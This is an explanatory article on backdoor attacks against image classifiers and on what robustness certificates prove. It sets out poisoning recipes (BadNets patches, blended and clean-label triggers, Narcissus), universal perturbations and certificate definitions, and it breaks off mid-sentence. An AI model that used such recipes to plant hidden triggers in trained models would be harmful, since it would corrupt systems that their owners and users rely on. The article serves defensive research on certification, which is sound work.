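# Backdoor attacks with norm-bounded triggers, and which training-time attacks a certificate can cover

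## What is a backdoor attack, and what does a robustness certificate promise?

A backdoor attack corrupts a machine-learning model during training. The attacker first chooses a pattern, called the trigger, and a label, called the target class. The trained model handles ordinary inputs correctly but assigns the target class to any input that contains the trigger. A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within a defined set can change a model's answer. Researchers built the first certificates for attacks that don't alter training.

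A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives an image as a list of numbers, such as 784 brightness values for a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels. A neural network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, often millions of numbers. A training set is a collection of inputs with their labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers match those labels as well as possible. The owner then checks the network on held-out images, which were not used in training.

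Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, sort attacks on such a system into two kinds. In an evasion attack the model is finished, and the attacker changes the input. In a poisoning attack the attacker changes the training set. A backdoor needs both moves, poison first and an altered input later. It also differs from the usual evasion attack in its economy, as Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, point out: an evasion attacker normally works out a fresh change for each image, while one trigger works on them all. (There are exceptions, called universal perturbations, single changes that fool a finished model on most inputs.)

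### The BadNets patch

The standard backdoor attack comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer measures the returned network's accuracy on held-out images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A dishonest trainer therefore has to plant a backdoor while keeping that accuracy high enough to pass.

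Their simplest experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and went like this:

1. Choose a trigger and a target class. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, a spot that Gu and colleagues had checked was dark in every clean image.
2. Pick a random fraction of the training images and stamp the trigger on copies of them.
3. Give the stamped copies the target class as their label, whatever digit they show.
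4. Add the copies to the training set and train the network. In some runs this took a change to the step size or batch size before the training error would settle.
5. At test time, add the pixel to a digit and the network returns the target class.

The network learns the backdoor through ordinary training. A stamped 7 with the label 4 looks like any other 7 apart from one pixel, so the network can fit it only by learning to respond to that pixel. Gu and colleagues inspected the first layer of their networks and found filters that only detected the trigger.

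They ran the attack on all 90 pairs of a source digit and a different target digit. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of stamped images. The attack still succeeded when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set. A customer who tests only with clean images cannot detect the attack.

The same attack also worked on photographs of American traffic signs. With a yellow square as the trigger, the network classified about 90% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

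In these runs the stamped images came from one source class. The broader version, which Wang and colleagues take as their definition of a backdoor, sends stamped inputs from every class to a single target. They write the stamping as a formula. For an image $x$, a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1, the stamped image is

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta .$$

The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. A patch is a mask that is 1 on a small square and 0 elsewhere.

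### The blended pattern

A patch is small but plain to see. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the trigger thinly over the whole image instead. They mixed a pattern $k$ into an image $x$ at a blend ratio $\alpha$:

$$x' = \alpha\,k + (1-\alpha)\,x .$$

This is the formula for a patch with the mask set to $\alpha$ everywhere. The patterns were a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the cartoon shows up like a watermark, but the noise is hard to spot.

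Chen and colleagues also assume a much weaker attacker than the dishonest trainer, one who knows nothing about the network or the training data and can only add some extra examples. They attacked a face-recognition system with a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They added 115 images blended with noise at $\alpha = 0.2$, all labeled as one target person. Accuracy on clean faces barely changed, from 97.83% without the poison to 97.82% with it.

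The backdoor worked better when the attacker applied the pattern more strongly at test time. The model identified fewer than 2% of faces as the target person at a ratio of 0.1, 54% at 0.2, and 97% at 0.5. So the attacker can keep the trigger faint in the training data, where someone might look, and strengthen it at test time. With the cartoon, 115 poisoned training examples at a ratio of 0.02 were enough for 83% success at a test ratio of 0.2.

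The figure of 115 in 600,000 makes the attack sound a little more impressive than it is. The average person in the dataset had fewer than 500 images, so the poisoned images would have made up about a fifth of those labeled with the target's name.

### Rates and labels

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions of three numbers that describe such an attack. The poison rate is the number of poisoned training examples divided by the size of the training set. The attack success rate is the probability that a test input with the trigger added receives the target class. Clean accuracy is the probability that the model labels an unmodified test input correctly. An attacker wants a low poison rate, a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy.

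Papers count successes differently. Chen and colleagues, for instance, counted a success only when the network's confidence in the target exceeded 0.85, as a working face-recognition system might require. Differences of a few percentage points between papers' success rates may therefore not be meaningful.

Both recipes so far are dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker puts a wrong label on the poisoned examples. Someone inspecting the training set could notice a 7 labeled 4 and remove it. A clean-label attack avoids this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged.

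Clean-label attacks are difficult because a network can recognise a stamped 4 from its shape, so training does little to make it rely on the stamp. Abbasi and colleagues describe the solution that Turner, Tsipras and Madry found in 2019, which is to alter the images with adversarial perturbations or a generative model before stamping them. This makes the true content harder for the network to recognise, so it relies on the trigger, while the label still looks right to a person. A clean-label attacker can also poison only images of the target class, which limits the poison rate to 1% in a dataset with 100 equal classes.

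### Why defenders want proofs

Researchers have proposed many defences. Some filter the training data, others change the training procedure, and most inspect or repair the model after training. The evidence for a defence is usually an experiment in which researchers run some known attacks, apply the defence, and report how far the attack success rate falls.

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) examined how good that evidence is by surveying 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, all but two of them from nine leading security and AI conferences. About 73% of the defences relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images. (The wording is "evaluated on" in the survey's introduction but "only on", a stronger claim, in its conclusion.) Roughly 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.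 Only 58% tested an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Most of the attacks in these tests were dirty-label attacks with visible triggers.

Abad and colleagues then tested 15 defences (their abstract counts 16) against five attacks, on three datasets and four network architectures, in more than 3,000 experiments. Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K. It kept average attack success at about 1% or less, with accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. The others either failed to stop the backdoor or severely reduced the model's accuracy. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Metasift cut accuracy to about 13%, even when the training data hadn't been poisoned. Undefended networks scored between 72% and 91%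 there.

Abad and colleagues left every defence at its default settings and acknowledge that the results likely understate how well several of them work. A careful user would tune the settings, but a defender facing a real attack doesn't know which attack to tune for. A good score on MNIST also probably shouldn't reassure anyone with a larger model.

Adaptive attackers are the more fundamental problem, because an experiment can only try attacks that somebody has already thought of. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK* (another survey of that name, on certificates against evasion), note that many defences against evasion failed once attackers adapted to them. A proof that covers every attack up to a stated size includes attacks nobody has invented yet, and an attacker who stays within that size gains nothing from knowing how the defence works. A certified defence can still have the other weaknesses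 that Abad and colleagues found, such as being slow or being tested only on MNIST.

### Measuring the size of a trigger

A proof about every trigger up to some size needs a measure of size. The usual choice is a norm, a function that turns a list of changes into one non-negative number. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the four in common use:

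- The l0 norm counts how many input values changed.
- The l1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of the changes.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

Norms can differ sharply on which of two triggers is smaller. For example, in a 28 by 28 image with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), one trigger could be a single white pixel on a black background, and the other a faint pattern that shifts every pixel by 0.1.

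| Change to the image | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels shift by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The faint pattern is ten times smaller than the single pixel in the l-infinity norm but nearly three times larger in the l2 norm. A guarantee against triggers with an l-infinity norm of at most 0.1 therefore covers the faint pattern but not the one-pixel trigger from BadNets. An l-infinity limit also suits blended triggers, because blending at ratio $\alpha$ changes each pixel by $\alpha(k-x)$, which on this scale is at most $\alpha$ in magnitude.

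### What a certificate proves

A certificate covers a set of attacks. Proving a model safe against one particular trigger is of little use because, as Meng and colleagues observe, the proof does not carry over to a different trigger of similar size, and the defender rarely knows the trigger's pattern, size or position in advance. The set therefore has to contain every change up to some limit.

Against evasion the set is easy to describe. Li and colleagues start from an input $x_0$ with true label $y_0$ and consider all inputs $x$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of it in the chosen norm. Write $f(x)_y$ for the score that the network gives to label $y$. For each wrong label $y'$, find the smallest lead that the right label can have over it:

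$$\mathcal{M}(y_0,y') = \min_{\|x-x_0\|\le\epsilon}\; f(x)_{y_0} - f(x)_{y'} .$$

If this number is positive for every wrong label, it certifies that no change of size $\epsilon$ or less can alter the answer on $x_0$. A backdoor attacker also tampers with the training data, so a limit on changes to the test input doesn't cover the whole attack. There is more than one way to define what a backdoor certificate should prove.

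Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete for common networks, so the running time can become impractically long as the network grows. Most methods instead compute a lower bound, a number that is provably no greater than the true minimum. If the lower bound is positive, so is the minimum.

A proof method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A lower-bound method is sound but usually not complete. For example, the right label's smallest lead might be 0.3 when the method can only show that it is at least −0.1. The model is then robust at that input, but the method fails to certify it. Some methods also use random sampling, and their certificates have a stated probability of error, such as 0.1%.

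An incomplete method can fail to give a certificate either because some small change flips the model's answer or because the method's bound is too loose, so the failure alone is not evidence of an attack. Showing that the model is vulnerable then requires finding a change that works, which is what attack algorithms try to do. A failure proves that such a change exists only if the method is complete, and the complete methods that Li and colleagues surveyed in 2020 had got no further than networks for CIFAR-10.

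The certified radius of an input is the largest attack size for which its certificate holds. Certified accuracy at a given size is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at that size. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 65 of those 90 have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its clean accuracy is 90% and its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 65%. If the certificates are sound, no attack of that size can push accuracy below 65%. The other 25 correctly classified images have no certificate at that size, so an attack might change the model's predictions on all, some or none of them.

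## When does a backdoor trigger act as a universal perturbation?

Once training ends, a backdoored model is fixed, and the attacker makes it give the wrong answer by adding one pattern to any image. Before BadNets appeared in 2017, researchers had already found patterns with this effect, called universal perturbations, in networks that nobody had tampered with. If a trigger is a universal perturbation of this kind, a proof about small changes to a trained model's inputs also applies to backdoors. Whether a trigger qualifies depends on how the attacker applies it and how large it is.

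### Universal perturbations in clean models

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single small change that would make an image classifier alter its answer on most photographs. The change is a vector $v$, with one number for each value in the image. If $\hat f(x)$ is the label that the model gives to image $x$, the fooling rate of $v$ is the share of images whose label changes when $v$ is added:

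$$p(v) = \Pr_x\left[\hat f(x+v) \neq \hat f(x)\right].$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call $v$ universal if its norm is below a chosen limit and its fooling rate is above a chosen level. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) similarly rate a whole model by the highest fooling rate that any vector with norm at most $\epsilon$ can reach.

The search for such a vector starts from $v = 0$ and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current $v$ already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra change that would change the label and adds it to $v$. Whenever $v$ exceeds the norm limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector inside the ball. It makes several passes through the images and stops once the fooling rate is high enough.

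Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed universal perturbations for six networks trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 images, and tested them on 50,000 others. They limited the l-infinity norm to 10 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, which is about 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1 and hard for a person to see. The fooling rates on the test images ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%. In a separate run, they limited the l2 norm to 2,000 and got rates between 82.0% and 90.3%. The average image has an l2 norm of about 50,000.

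On one of the networks, random vectors with an l2 norm of 2,000 fooled only 10% of the images, while the universal perturbation fooled 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain the gap by the shape of the boundaries between labels. The direction of the shortest route to the nearest boundary is similar from one image to the next. When they drew a random vector from the 100 most common directions, it fooled 38% of images. The perturbations also carried over between networks. The one computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on more than half of the images.

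### The order of events

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, treat universal attacks and backdoor attacks as two ways of making a universal perturbation. They distinguish the two by their order: a universal attacker searches for a vector that fools an already trained model, while a backdoor attacker chooses the vector first and then alters the training until the model responds to it.

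A backdoor attack is harder to carry out than a universal perturbation attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, call backdoors "weaker versions" of universal perturbations because the attacker has to interfere with training and usually has to change the input afterwards too. An attacker using a universal perturbation only has to change the input, but needs some access to the model or a similar one.

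The extra work lets a backdoor attacker choose the pattern and the label freely, whereas in the experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the search determined the labels. The pattern can also cover much less of the image. For example, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor in an ImageNet model and could activate it with a single pixel.

After training, none of this history matters to a proof about the model's answers. Suppose the defender has $n$ test images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with true labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Zeng and colleagues ask what share of them the model still gets right under the worst vector in the ball, when the same vector is added to every image:

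$$W(\epsilon) = \min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : \hat f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\,\}.$$

The minimum runs over every vector in the ball, so it makes no difference who chose the vector or when.

Now take a trigger $t$ with norm at most $\epsilon$ and a target class that makes up a share $r$ of the test images. Let $s$ be the attack success rate on the remaining images. Each success is an image that the model gets wrong, so the accuracy with the trigger added is at most $1-s(1-r)$. It is also at least $W(\epsilon)$, because $t$ is one of the vectors in the ball. Putting the two together gives

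$$s \le \frac{1-W(\epsilon)}{1-r}.$$

With ten equally common classes and a worst-case accuracy of 90%, no trigger in the ball can succeed on more than about 11% of the images from other classes. The defender does not need to know the pattern, the target class or anything about the training data. (The bound holds for these $n$ images. Extending it to images outside the sample takes a further statistical argument.)

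A sample-wise certificate, which lets the attacker choose a different vector for every image, gives the same protection. The attacker could choose the same vector each time, so the accuracy that a sample-wise method proves is never higher than $W(\epsilon)$. That accuracy may be much lower, because the method also guards against attacks that no single trigger could carry out.

### Adding a pattern and replacing pixels

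The bound on $s$ relies on the model receiving exactly $x+t$, with the same $t$ every time. Many backdoor attacks don't work like that.

A patch replaces pixels. By the Neural Cleanse stamping formula, with mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$, the change is

$$x' - x = m(\Delta - x),$$

and this depends on $x$. A white pixel stamped on a black background raises the brightness by 1. On mid-grey it raises it by 0.5, and on white it changes nothing. The one-pixel trigger from BadNets fell on a spot that was always dark, so in that experiment replacing and adding came to the same thing. On photographs of traffic signs they don't.

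Blending also changes each image differently, though to a lesser degree. The change at ratio $\alpha$ is $\alpha k - \alpha x$. The first term is a fixed vector, the faint pattern, but the second dims each image in proportion to its own brightness, so no single vector describes the change for all images. Since no pixel moves by more than $\alpha$, a sample-wise certificate at that l-infinity radius still covers the blended trigger, but a certificate for shared vectors, strictly speaking, does not.

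Even when the attacker adds the same trigger to every image, clipping can make the resulting perturbation vector differ between images. Brightness has to stay between 0 and 1, so software cuts off anything outside that range. If the trigger adds 0.1 to a pixel, a pixel at 0.5 goes up to 0.6, but a pixel at 0.95 only goes up to 1. Clipping never makes a change larger, so the result stays inside the ball in all four of the usual norms.

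The defender can fix this simply by treating the clipping as the first step of the model, which then classifies the clipped image. The attacker adds the same $t$ to every input of this combined model, so the bound applies again.

If clipping is allowed after a shared vector is added, universal perturbations also include patches made only of pure black and pure white pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, adding 1 and then clipping turns any pixel white, and subtracting 1 and then clipping turns any pixel black. Patches containing grey are not included, because no fixed amount turns every starting brightness into the same grey.

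The comparison with universal perturbations does not apply to triggers such as a warp of the whole image, a real object in the scene, or a feature that some inputs already have. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a model certified as robust to small changes is safe from backdoors that act like universal perturbations, but that "by no means all" backdoors do.

### Which version of the trigger has to be small?

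An attacker can make the trigger stronger at test time than it was during training, as Chen and colleagues did with their blended patterns. A proof about the finished model depends only on the test-time strength, but the perturbation size given in a paper is often the training-time strength.

In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) kept their trigger within an l-infinity norm of 16/255 in the poisoned training images, then made it three times stronger at test time. A certificate would need a radius of 48/255, rather than 16/255, to cover the attack as they ran it. The same paper lists three earlier clean-label attacks that also kept to 16/255 in the training images but used triggers with a norm of 255/255, the largest possible change to a pixel, at test time.

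Most backdoor research assumes no norm limit on the trigger. Zeng, Shi and colleagues do assume one, but concede that the assumption "is not widely accepted in traditional backdoor settings". They tested their certificate on a blended trigger with an l-infinity norm of 5/255 and on a BadNets patch with a norm of 255/255. A norm limit is realistic for the blended trigger, but a limit large enough to cover the patch would allow any change to an image.

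### How the norm decides what is small

Which of two triggers is smaller depends on the norm, as the single pixel and the faint pattern showed earlier. The same holds for a larger patch and a fainter shift. On the same 28 by 28 greyscale image, let one trigger be a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on a black corner, and let the other raise every pixel by 5/255. Ignoring clipping, their sizes are:

| Trigger | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
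|---|---|---|---|---|
| White 3 by 3 patch on a black corner | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Every pixel raised by 5/255 | 784 | 15.4 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

The patch's l2 norm is $\sqrt{9 \times 1^2} = 3$, and the shift's is $\sqrt{784} \times 5/255 \approx 0.55$. The shift is 51 times smaller than the patch in the l-infinity norm but 87 times larger in the l0 norm.

A defender would need an l-infinity ball of radius 1 to cover the patch. With clipping, that ball contains the vector that turns every image white. The images are then identical, so any model gives them all the same label and can be right about only one class. No model can therefore have a useful certificate at that radius.

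An l2 ball of radius 3 is a more sensible way to cover the patch, but it is still demanding because it also contains every other pattern with an l2 norm of up to 3, including a shift of 3/28, or about 0.11, on every pixel at once. An l0 ball of size 9 is closer to what the attacker does, since it contains all changes to any nine pixels but excludes the faint shift across the whole image.

The l2 ranking can even change with the size of the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Raising each by 5/255 gives an l2 norm of about 7.6, while a white 3 by 3 patch on black changes 27 values and has an l2 norm of about 5.2. The faint shift is therefore the larger trigger in the l2 norm here, although it was the smaller one on the small grey image. Its l-infinity norm is 5/255 on both images.

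### Why a universal perturbation is no proof of a backdoor

If no vector in the ball fools the model on more than a few images, then no additive trigger in the ball works. A defender who finds a small vector that fools a model on most images has found a real weakness, but this doesn't show that an attacker planted a backdoor. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such vectors for all six of their networks, with no attacker involved in the training.

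Such a vector could be called a natural trigger, since it works as a trigger but nobody planted it. The standard definition of a pixel-pattern backdoor, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov state it, excludes natural triggers because it requires that the backdoored model give a stamped image the attacker's label while a normal model trained for the same task still gives the correct one. The distinction is clear, but applying it requires a normal model for comparison, and a defender who had one would probably use it instead of the suspect model.

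The label that images move to is a poor test for a planted trigger. A backdoor sends images to one chosen label, and a natural perturbation tends to send them to just a few. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded which label most perturbed images of each class moved to in a network called GoogLeNet. The classes fell into separate groups, and in each group most classes moved to a single "dominant" label. The researchers suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which makes them easy to reach from anywhere.

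Trigger size is a better clue to whether a backdoor was planted. According to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, any image classifier can be fooled by large patches, so detection tools such as Neural Cleanse treat only unusually small ones as suspicious. In their comparison of attacks, planted backdoors can be both universal and small, while universal perturbations of unmodified models cannot be small.

The experiments on ImageNet are consistent with this because they bounded the perturbations in a different norm. Those perturbations were hardly visible, changing no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255, but they could change every pixel. A one-pixel backdoor is tiny in the l0 norm, yet it may change that pixel as much as possible. A clean model can be quite safe from any single-pixel change and still be very vulnerable to a faint pattern over the whole image, so the l0 norm separates planted triggers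 from natural ones much better than the l-infinity norm does.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also describe the overlap in terms of features. A classifier relies on input features that predict a label, some of which mean nothing to a person. An attacker using a universal perturbation studies the model to find such a feature, while a backdoor attacker introduces a new one during training. Both then add the feature to an image that shouldn't have it.

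Natural perturbations are also hard to remove. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reached a fooling rate of 93.7% on the VGG-F network. They then trained it for five more passes through a dataset in which about half of the images carried a universal perturbation. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network fooled 76.2% of images. After a second round of this training, the fooling rate was 80.0%.

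Any sound certificate for these networks at an l-infinity radius of 10/255 would be weak, however carefully their owners had guarded the training data. To get a strong certificate, a defender must make the model robust to shared perturbations in general, which is harder than keeping backdoors out.

### Triggers that begin as universal perturbations

The two families also overlap because an attacker can take a universal perturbation from one model and plant it in another. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the attacker trains a clean video classifier and searches for a patch that makes it assign the target class to videos of every other class. Because the attack is clean-label, the attacker stamps this patch only on videos of the target class.

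Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of patch, all 20 by 20 pixels, on a video dataset with 101 classes of human action. They poisoned 30% of the videos in the target class, about 0.3% of all the data. The attack succeeded 0.0% of the time with a fixed pattern, 2.2% with random patterns, and 61.1% with the patch from the search. When they also disguised the content of the poisoned videos with adversarial noise, the success rate of the searched patch rose to 82.2%.

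Such a large difference between otherwise identical attacks suggests that when the labels are correct, so the model can learn without relying much on the trigger, the attacker does much better with a pattern that already resembles the target class. The results with more poison also hint at this. The success rate stayed above 60% while between 20% and 70% of the target class carried the patch, then collapsed, and was close to zero when every video in the class carried it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that with so few clean examples, the model no longer learns the ordinary features of the class, which the patch imitates. If so, this backdoor depends on clean training examples as well as poisoned ones.

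Their patch replaces pixels and has no norm limit of its own. (The paper does use a limit of 16, but for the adversarial noise on the training videos.) *Narcissus* is closer to the norm-bounded case, because its trigger is an additive vector. Zeng and colleagues start with a stand-in model, which they train on other public images and then on examples of the target class. They look for the vector that, when added to images of the target class, makes the stand-in most confident of that class:

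$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \sum_{x \in D_t} L\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\, t\big).$$

Here $D_t$ is the set of target-class images, $t$ is now the target label, $f_{\text{sur}}$ is the stand-in model, and the loss $L$ is small when the model is confident in that label. After each step of the search, the attacker clips every entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. The attacker expects that a vector that moves bird images further into the bird region should move other images there too.

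When this trigger was added to 25 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, all 25 of them correctly labeled birds, the victim model classified 97.4% of triggered images from other classes as birds. Three other clean-label attacks, which used arbitrary patterns with the same target and number of poisoned images, had success rates between 1.4% and 3.2%. The stand-in didn't need to have the same architecture as the victim, and the success rate was at least 82% in all nine pairings of three architectures.

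It is less certain that the trigger was a universal perturbation for the victim model before any poisoning. Zeng, Pan and colleagues report a success rate of 0.44% for a clean model. Ordinary mistakes would produce about the same rate, since the model misclassified 4.4% of images and there were nine possible wrong labels. Their table doesn't show whether the test images carried the trigger. If they did, the trigger had almost no effect until the model was trained on 25 poisoned images.

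## What can it mean to certify a model against backdoors?

A certificate against evasion compares the label a model gives an input with the label it gives after a small change to that input. A backdoor attack also changes the training set, so there are more labels to compare, and researchers differ on which ones to use.

Weber and colleagues treat training and classification as a single function, which makes the options easy to list. Write $h(x,D)$ for the label that a model gives to input $x$ after training on dataset $D$. Let $D$ be the clean training set, $D'$ the same set after the attacker has changed it, and $t$ the trigger that the attacker adds at test time. Then there are four labels:

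| | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training set | $h(x,D)$ | $h(x+t,D)$ |
| Poisoned training set | $h(x,D')$ | $h(x+t,D')$ |

The attacker wants the bottom right label to be the target class. A guarantee against backdoors states that this label equals one of the other three, and it matters a great deal which one. (The certificate in *CBD* (2023) is of another sort and concerns whether a detector will notice the backdoor.)

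### The finished-model certificate

A finished-model certificate takes a trained model $\hat f$ as given and compares labels within one row of the table:

$$\hat f(x+\delta)=\hat f(x)\quad\text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon .$$

A certificate at $x$ guarantees that no change of size $\epsilon$ or less alters the model's label for $x$. A certificate for shared triggers bounds how many test images a single vector can cause the model to misclassify. Both certificates apply to one fixed model.

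The attacker may have done anything before the model was finished, such as replacing images, flipping labels, rewriting the training code or editing the weights. The only restriction is on the test input, which the attacker can change by at most $\epsilon$. The defender must have the finished model and choose a norm and a radius, but doesn't need the training data or control over training. To prove how many test images the model still classifies correctly, the defender also needs some clean, labeled images.

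Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov caution that this kind of proof can cover small changes that ought to alter the label. A horizontal line across the top of a handwritten 1 can make it a 7. If the ball is large enough to contain that line, a model certified there gives both images the same label, so it must be wrong about one of them.

The comparison also uses $\hat f(x)$, a label from the same suspect model. If poisoning makes the model label a certain 7 as a 4 with or without the trigger, the label never changes and the certificate holds. Certified accuracy excludes such an image because it counts only images whose labels are both certified and correct.

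### The training-stability certificate

Weber and colleagues prove something different. Their guarantee keeps the test input fixed and varies the training set, so it compares labels within the right-hand column of the table. The attacker replaces $r$ of the $n$ training examples. In each one, the attacker adds a pattern $\delta_i$ to the image, and may change the label from $y_i$ to $\tilde y_i$:

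$$D'=\{(x_i+\delta_i,\,\tilde y_i) : i\le r\}\ \cup\ \{(x_i,\,y_i) : r<i\le n\}.$$

Let $D_0$ be this dataset with every $\delta_i$ set to zero. The guarantee is

$$h(x+t,D')=h(x+t,D_0)\quad\text{whenever}\quad \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\|\delta_i\|_2^2}<R .$$

A triggered input gets the same label whether or not the training images carried the trigger. The limit $R$ applies to the training set as a whole, so a pattern with an l2 norm of 0.1 added to 100 images has a total norm of $\sqrt{100\times 0.1^2}=1$.

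The guarantee places no limit on $t$, the change to the test input. This is possible only because the guarantee is so weak, covering only whether poisoning changes the model's label for $x+t$. Suppose $x$ is a 7 and $t$ is a vector that turns it into an ordinary 4. Any decent model labels $x+t$ a 4, with or without poisoning, so the guarantee holds.

RAB trains many models on noisy copies of the dataset and takes a vote over their predictions, so the defender must control the training and cannot use it to certify a model that someone else has already trained. The defender also needs the dataset and an upper limit on the attacker's total change, to compare with $R$.

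Weber and colleagues justify this goal by arguing that, when the two labels agree, the attacker has gained nothing from knowing which pattern is in the training set. The goal is reasonable because it isolates the damage done by the poisoning. But they also write that the attacker then cannot systematically send triggered inputs to the target class. This does not follow, because a model trained without the patterns might assign those inputs to that class anyway.

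### What happens to the altered labels

Weber and colleagues sometimes compare against a model trained on "clean features" and sometimes against a model trained on the clean dataset. Their equations support only the first, weaker description. They obtain $D_0$ from $D'$ by setting each $\delta_i$ to zero, which leaves the labels $\tilde y_i$ unchanged. Their main theorem on Gaussian noise also leaves the labels unchanged, because in their notation adding patterns to a dataset changes only the images.

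For a dirty-label attack, then, $D_0$ is a set in which some normal 7s are labeled 4, not the clean training set. In the BadNets attack, where the stamped images are extra copies, $D_0$ would contain the same 7 twice, once labeled 7 and once labeled 4. A model trained on $D_0$ might be nearly as good as a clean one if few labels are wrong. If many are wrong, it may classify some 7s as 4s even without a trigger, and the certificate would only show that the poisoned model agrees with the one trained on $D_0$.

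In the extreme case, the attacker changes only the labels. All the $\delta_i$ are then zero, so $D'$ and $D_0$ are the same dataset and the guarantee is trivially true, however much the changed labels harm the model. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that a system with their defence can still be vulnerable to label flipping, and leave a method that handles both attacks to future work.

A clean-label attack doesn't have this problem. The attacker keeps the true labels, so $D_0$ is the clean dataset, and the patterns $\delta_i$ can include any adversarial noise on the poisoned images as well as the trigger. A certificate that compares two training sets can cover dirty labels too. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) also defines a certified backdoor defence for a test input that already carries the trigger, but it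 lets the attacker add, delete or arbitrarily modify some training examples, including their labels.

Neither definition depends on the true label of $x$. Weber and colleagues use that label when they measure certified accuracy, which counts a triggered test image only if its certified radius exceeds the size of the pattern and the predicted label is correct. Their figures are therefore more meaningful than the guarantee alone. However, Weber and colleagues can check correctness only for the triggers they tried, and a user who receives an unlabeled image can't check it.

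### The joint certificate

The remaining comparison is along the diagonal of the table, between the label after the whole attack and the label with no attack. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, define it with one distance for training sets and another for inputs:

$$h(x',D')=h(x,D)\quad\text{whenever}\quad d_{\text{train}}(D,D')\le R \ \text{ and }\ d_{\text{input}}(x,x')\le\epsilon .$$

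The certificate guarantees that the predicted label is the same as it would be with clean training and a clean input, provided the attacker changes the training set by at most $R$, as measured by $d_{\text{train}}$, and the test input by at most $\epsilon$. As with RAB, the defender must run the training and must assume both limits. If $d_{\text{train}}$ counts every example altered in any way, the guarantee is relative to a model trained on the true clean dataset, including its original labels.

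RAB's full title also includes "Provable Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks", but the two papers prove different statements. Saxena and colleagues use "backdoor robustness" to mean the joint guarantee, and note that some earlier notions do not cover joint changes to training and test data.

Joint guarantees are not new. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Wang, Cao and colleagues treated training plus prediction as one function and added noise to both the training data and the test input. They called the approach feasible in theory but found it had limited effectiveness on a subset of MNIST. RAB's most general theorem is also joint, covering changes to a clean input, a clean dataset, or both. But to cover a change to the test input, the method needs random noise on that input. Weber and colleagues found that drawing fresh noise for each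 model gave a weaker bound, so they fixed the noise for each model and proved the narrower guarantee.

A joint certificate implies the other two within its limits. If no permitted attack changes the label, then all four labels in the table are equal, and so any two of them are. The reverse route is also open in principle. Suppose a defender shows that poisoning did not change the label of the clean input, which is the training-stability guarantee with $t=0$, and also has a finished-model certificate for the poisoned model at $x$. Then

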